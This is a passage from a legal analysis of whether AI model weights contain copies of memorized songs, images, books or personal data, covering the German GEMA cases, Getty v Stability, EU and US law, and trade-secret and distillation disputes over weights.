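Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* disputes that the songs are "in" the model, arguing that a saved model is a statistical representation of patterns, which nobody can open to read a song. But a compressed e-book can't be read directly either. The commentary is more convincing on responsibility, where it argues that the user who elicits and exploits the text should be mainly responsible and that providers should have to take reasonable precautions, such as filters. This argument is stronger for an elaborate attack than for a user who simply asks for a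 song's lyrics.

*Lost in (incidental) memorization* proposes a narrower test, under which weights contain a copy of a work only if someone can perceive it through normal use of the medium. Lyrics that appear after a simple request might pass that test, while a novel that researchers recover only by getting past a service's safeguards might not. However, "normal use" depends on the service around the model, so the same weights could contain a copy when someone runs them without filters but not when a company runs them behind good ones.

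### Photographs in Stable Diffusion

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from descriptions. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim, which concerned training, because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It kept its claim that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

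The High Court accepted that an infringing copy doesn't have to be a physical object, but held that it must at some point have contained the protected work. It found that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. Lemley and Cooper quote the judgment's explanation that the weights don't directly store the pixels of billions of training images, and that a single image has only a limited effect on them.

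That describes a typical image, but a model could still memorize a few unusual or often repeated ones. Lemley and Cooper also cite research that extracted training images from Stable Diffusion. Getty didn't rely on such images, arguing instead that a model could be an infringing copy even if it retained nothing, because making it had involved copying. The court rejected that broad theory, so its ruling is weak evidence of how a court would rule if a claimant proved that a model had memorized particular photographs.

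MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* describes a choice between judging a model by its behaviour and judging it by its internal architecture. The Munich court asked whether the model could regenerate the lyrics, while the London court asked whether the weights stored the images.

Whether weights contain a copy matters most when a developer trains a model abroad. If they do, distributing the file also distributes the copy, and the author can sue wherever someone runs the model. If they don't, a developer can train in a country with permissive rules and then distribute the model elsewhere. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty has asked the Court of Appeal to hold Stability liable for infringement in the UK. The High Court's ruling stands unless the appeal succeeds.

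### Tunes in Suno

GEMA's second case was against Suno, whose model turns short descriptions into songs. The case concerned six existing songs, and the Munich court found that Suno had copied works such as Boney M.'s "Daddy Cool" and Alphaville's "Big in Japan", according to World IP Review's *Music rightsholders win key victory against Suno AI in Germany*.

Suno had converted recordings into numbers and rounded them to a limited set of levels. Conventus Law explains that this discards fine detail, so the model doesn't contain the recordings. The court still found that the model contained the songs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which also discard detail to save space. The comparison works because a composition is different from a recording of it. A piano version of "Daddy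 Cool" contains none of Boney M.'s original recording, but it copies the tune.

GEMA's prompts to Suno contained only the lyrics, a style tag and the title. Because the prompts supplied the lyrics, finding them in the output proves nothing about the weights. A recognizable tune is much better evidence that the weights contain a copy, since the tune had to come from the model.

Lemley and Cooper point out that a compressed file, such as an MP3, produces the same imperfect copy every time, while a model may produce the song on one attempt and something else on the next. This difference could matter on appeal, but greedy decoding removes the variation and can make a model as repeatable as an MP3 player.

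The court found that Suno had infringed copyright by copying the songs for training in the United States, by storing them in a model in Germany, by offering that model to the public, and through its outputs. For the training copies, it applied American law and spent 30 pages on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. American courts don't have to follow its conclusion.

The finding about storage in Germany depended partly on a missed deadline. Suno denied that its model was on German servers, but filed the denial too late for the court to consider it. The court ordered Suno to stop offering the six songs and to tell GEMA how much it has earned, so that the court can set damages later.

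### The opinion for the EU's highest court

The EU's Court of Justice could eventually confirm or reject the Munich approach, because national courts in the EU must follow its interpretation of EU law. In its first case on generative AI, Like Company v Google, a Hungarian publisher claims that Google used its news articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in Gemini's answers.

The publisher's main example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary described a 25-metre pool and public criticism of the plan, neither of which was in the article, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026). An answer with invented details is poor evidence that a model memorized the original.

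On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, one of the court's Advocates General, gave the judges an independent recommendation. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) discusses "the trained model in itself" separately from the copying that happens before and during training, but does so in a part that Szpunar calls hypothetical. Nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and the publisher is relying on a right that covers only online uses of press publications, which in Szpunar's view excludes training. Szpunar therefore advises the court not to answer the questions about training, and warns that some views on these matters are provisional.

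Advocate General Szpunar's opinion isn't binding, and the judges have only begun deliberating, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Szpunar says that the text-and-data-mining exception generally permits training. That doesn't by itself settle whether the exception also covers text that remains in the finished model. The Munich court distinguished between the two.

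Szpunar's main advice is about chatbots that look up articles while answering. He says they are allowed to repeat facts but can infringe a publisher's rights if they bypass a paywall or reuse an article's wording so recognizably that readers no longer need the original. Moving documents from the weights to a database therefore doesn't remove every copyright problem.

### The undecided question in the United States

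No American court has decided whether weights contain copies of memorized works. Several have rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything it was trained on, and the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* called one version of it "nonsensical". Fair use rulings haven't settled the question, because they concern the copies developers make for training. Two California judges found such copying fair in 2025. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's case summaries to build a competing legal search tool.

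The Copyright Act defines a copy as a physical object that holds a work in lasting form, by any technology, and from which the work can be perceived or reproduced, if necessary with a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a disk storing a model's weights meets this definition for any work the model has memorized, because the weights encode that work. Their argument covers only memorized works. The writer Ted Chiang had compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, and they reply that some parts of the picture are perfectly sharp.

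The U.S. Copyright Office took a similar view in its 2025 report, reasoning that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so any protected expression they retain is fixed too. Lemley and Cooper point out that the office cited no case for this. The report may influence judges, but they don't have to follow it.

Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. They compare a model with a word processor, which contains every letter needed to write *Hamlet*. Nobody would say that the program contains the play, because the user would have to type all of it. By contrast, someone who opens a stored file needs only its name. The argument that a model contains a work gets stronger as the user has to supply less of it.

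They divide works into three groups:

- **Works that come out reliably.** Llama 3.1 70B produces nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a few opening words, and the same procedure gives the same result each time. A court would probably find a copy.
- **Works that don't come out.** Thousands of attempts produce no significant part of *Sandman Slim*, although Meta trained the model on it. A court would probably find no copy.
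- **Works that come out only occasionally.** If one attempt in 1,000 reproduces the text, it is hard to call that result a stored copy without saying the same of the other 999.

Under this approach, a model could contain no copy of a book one year and an infringing copy the next, even if its weights hadn't changed. Whether extraction is straightforward depends on the methods available, and researchers keep finding better ones. Lemley and Cooper call the likely result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, but says he had no clients as of July 2026.

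If weights can be copies, the legal problem extends to anyone who downloads them. Suppose the accounting firm had built its assistant on Llama 3.1 70B. Downloading the model would have made another copy of *Harry Potter*, even if no customer ever asked about the book. The firm might still have a fair-use defence, but it would need one even though it never chose to use the book.

### When weights contain personal data

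Data-protection law can apply to much smaller pieces of information than copyright law. Copyright does not protect a telephone number, but the number is personal data if it relates to an identifiable person.

Regulators at first disagreed about whether weights can contain personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models don't store personal data, because they hold only fragments of words and the relationships between them. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national authorities, rejected any such general rule in its *Opinion 28/2024*.

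The board holds that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. The model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the personal data directly from it or obtain the data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must judge this case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

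The opinion lists resistance to membership inference, model inversion and the reproduction of training data among the things authorities can examine. It also distinguishes a public model from one available only to employees, because the likely attackers differ. A failed attempt to extract one phone number would therefore not be enough to show that a model is anonymous.

The accounting firm would probably fail this test if it had fine-tuned its assistant several times on unedited tickets. Experiments have recovered most of the tested passages from models trained that way. If the weights contain personal data, the firm needs a legal basis for storing and using them, and a customer's employee could ask it to delete that data. The board says that authorities may in some cases order the developer of an unlawfully trained model to erase the model itself.

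### What the developer owns

Henderson and Lemley argue that American copyright probably doesn't cover model weights, because no human author chose the numbers. A developer may therefore be unable to use copyright to stop others from copying its weights. The cost of training doesn't change that, since the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that the effort of compiling a telephone directory didn't make its listings original.

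European law offers some alternatives, but none clearly fits weights. British law recognizes computer-generated works and treats the person who made the arrangements for creating them as the author, but weights would still have to qualify as an original work. The EU protects substantial investment in databases whose items can be accessed individually. A single weight means nothing by itself, so this protection probably doesn't apply.

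Trade-secret law fits private weights much better than copyright does, because it requires no human author. The owner only has to take reasonable measures to keep the secret. In *E. I. duPont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over a half-built DuPont chemical plant to learn about a secret process. A federal appeals court held that DuPont didn't have to build a roof over the unfinished plant to keep its rights.

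For the accounting firm, reasonable steps would include limiting who can download its adapter, recording access, and having employees and contractors sign confidentiality agreements. The adapter can be a secret even though the model underneath it is public. In the Ding prosecution, an American jury convicted the defendant of stealing a developer's AI secrets, although the stolen files contained no weights.

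Parameter recovery is a harder case because American law permits reverse engineering, so someone who calculates weights from answers they obtained honestly has a strong defence. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive also permits people to study and test products, but for a product in their lawful possession, this applies only if no valid duty restricts them from acquiring the secret. A ban on reverse engineering in the terms of use may therefore be more effective in the EU than in the US.

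### Whether distillation breaks more than a contract

A distiller doesn't obtain the weights, and the provider has already shown each answer to a customer. The closest precedent for a trade-secret claim may be *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a competitor used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court held that taking so many quotes could misappropriate the secret database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

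A model provider could argue that millions of answers, like Compulife's quotes, together reveal something that no single answer does. But the quotes reproduced part of Compulife's database, while a student model learns to imitate the teacher's behavior using different weights. The provider's argument is stronger if the distiller obtained hidden reasoning that the provider had tried to keep secret.

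Claims under terms of use also face obstacles in the United States. The lyrics website Genius suspected that Google was displaying transcriptions from its pages, so it planted a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes that spelled "red handed" in Morse code, and found it in Google's results. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, so it sued over its terms of use. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2022 because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to a ban on copying.

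A provider that found its watermark in a rival's model could face the same problem. It might argue that a promise not to build a competing product differs from a promise not to copy text, but no court has settled that question for distillation.

A provider may also have claims over conduct other than training. Opening accounts under false names could be fraud, and bypassing access controls could violate computer-misuse laws. American copyright law also prohibits breaking digital locks on protected works, but a provider using that rule to protect encrypted reasoning would first have to show that copyright covers text written by a model. A competitor that paid for an ordinary account under its own name has probably breached only the contract, if the relevant term is enforceable.

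### Valuable weights that supposedly contain nobody's work

Developers guard model weights as some of their most valuable property, and the value comes from what training encoded in them. When authors sue, the same companies often deny that the weights contain anyone's work. In the Like Company case, for example, Google argued that Gemini doesn't store or retrieve copies of articles, according to the law firm William Fry.

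A developer can consistently claim that its model's weights are a trade secret and that they contain no copy of the training text. Trade-secret law protects almost any kind of useful information, while copyright protects only expression. A chef who has read a thousand cookbooks can have a valuable secret recipe without keeping a copy of any of them. This argument is a good answer to most authors, because most training text leaves very little in the weights.

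The argument that weights contain no copies fails for works that a model can reproduce at length. A developer could concede those copies and defend them as fair use, which would fit the evidence better than denying that they exist. Copies in a closed model are harder to prove because an author who suspects memorization can't test the weights. A court can address this by letting experts examine the model under a confidentiality order, so that the author can get evidence without the developer's trade secrets becoming public.

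Distillation sharpens the conflict, because a developer who says that models may freely learn from other people's writing will struggle to explain why a rival's model may not learn from its own model's answers. Developers usually reply that the rival agreed not to do this and lied to get access. That complaint is reasonable, but authors can make a similar one when a developer bypasses restrictions on their work. The Munich court held that Suno had no lawful access to the songs because it had circumvented YouTube's restrictions on downloading.
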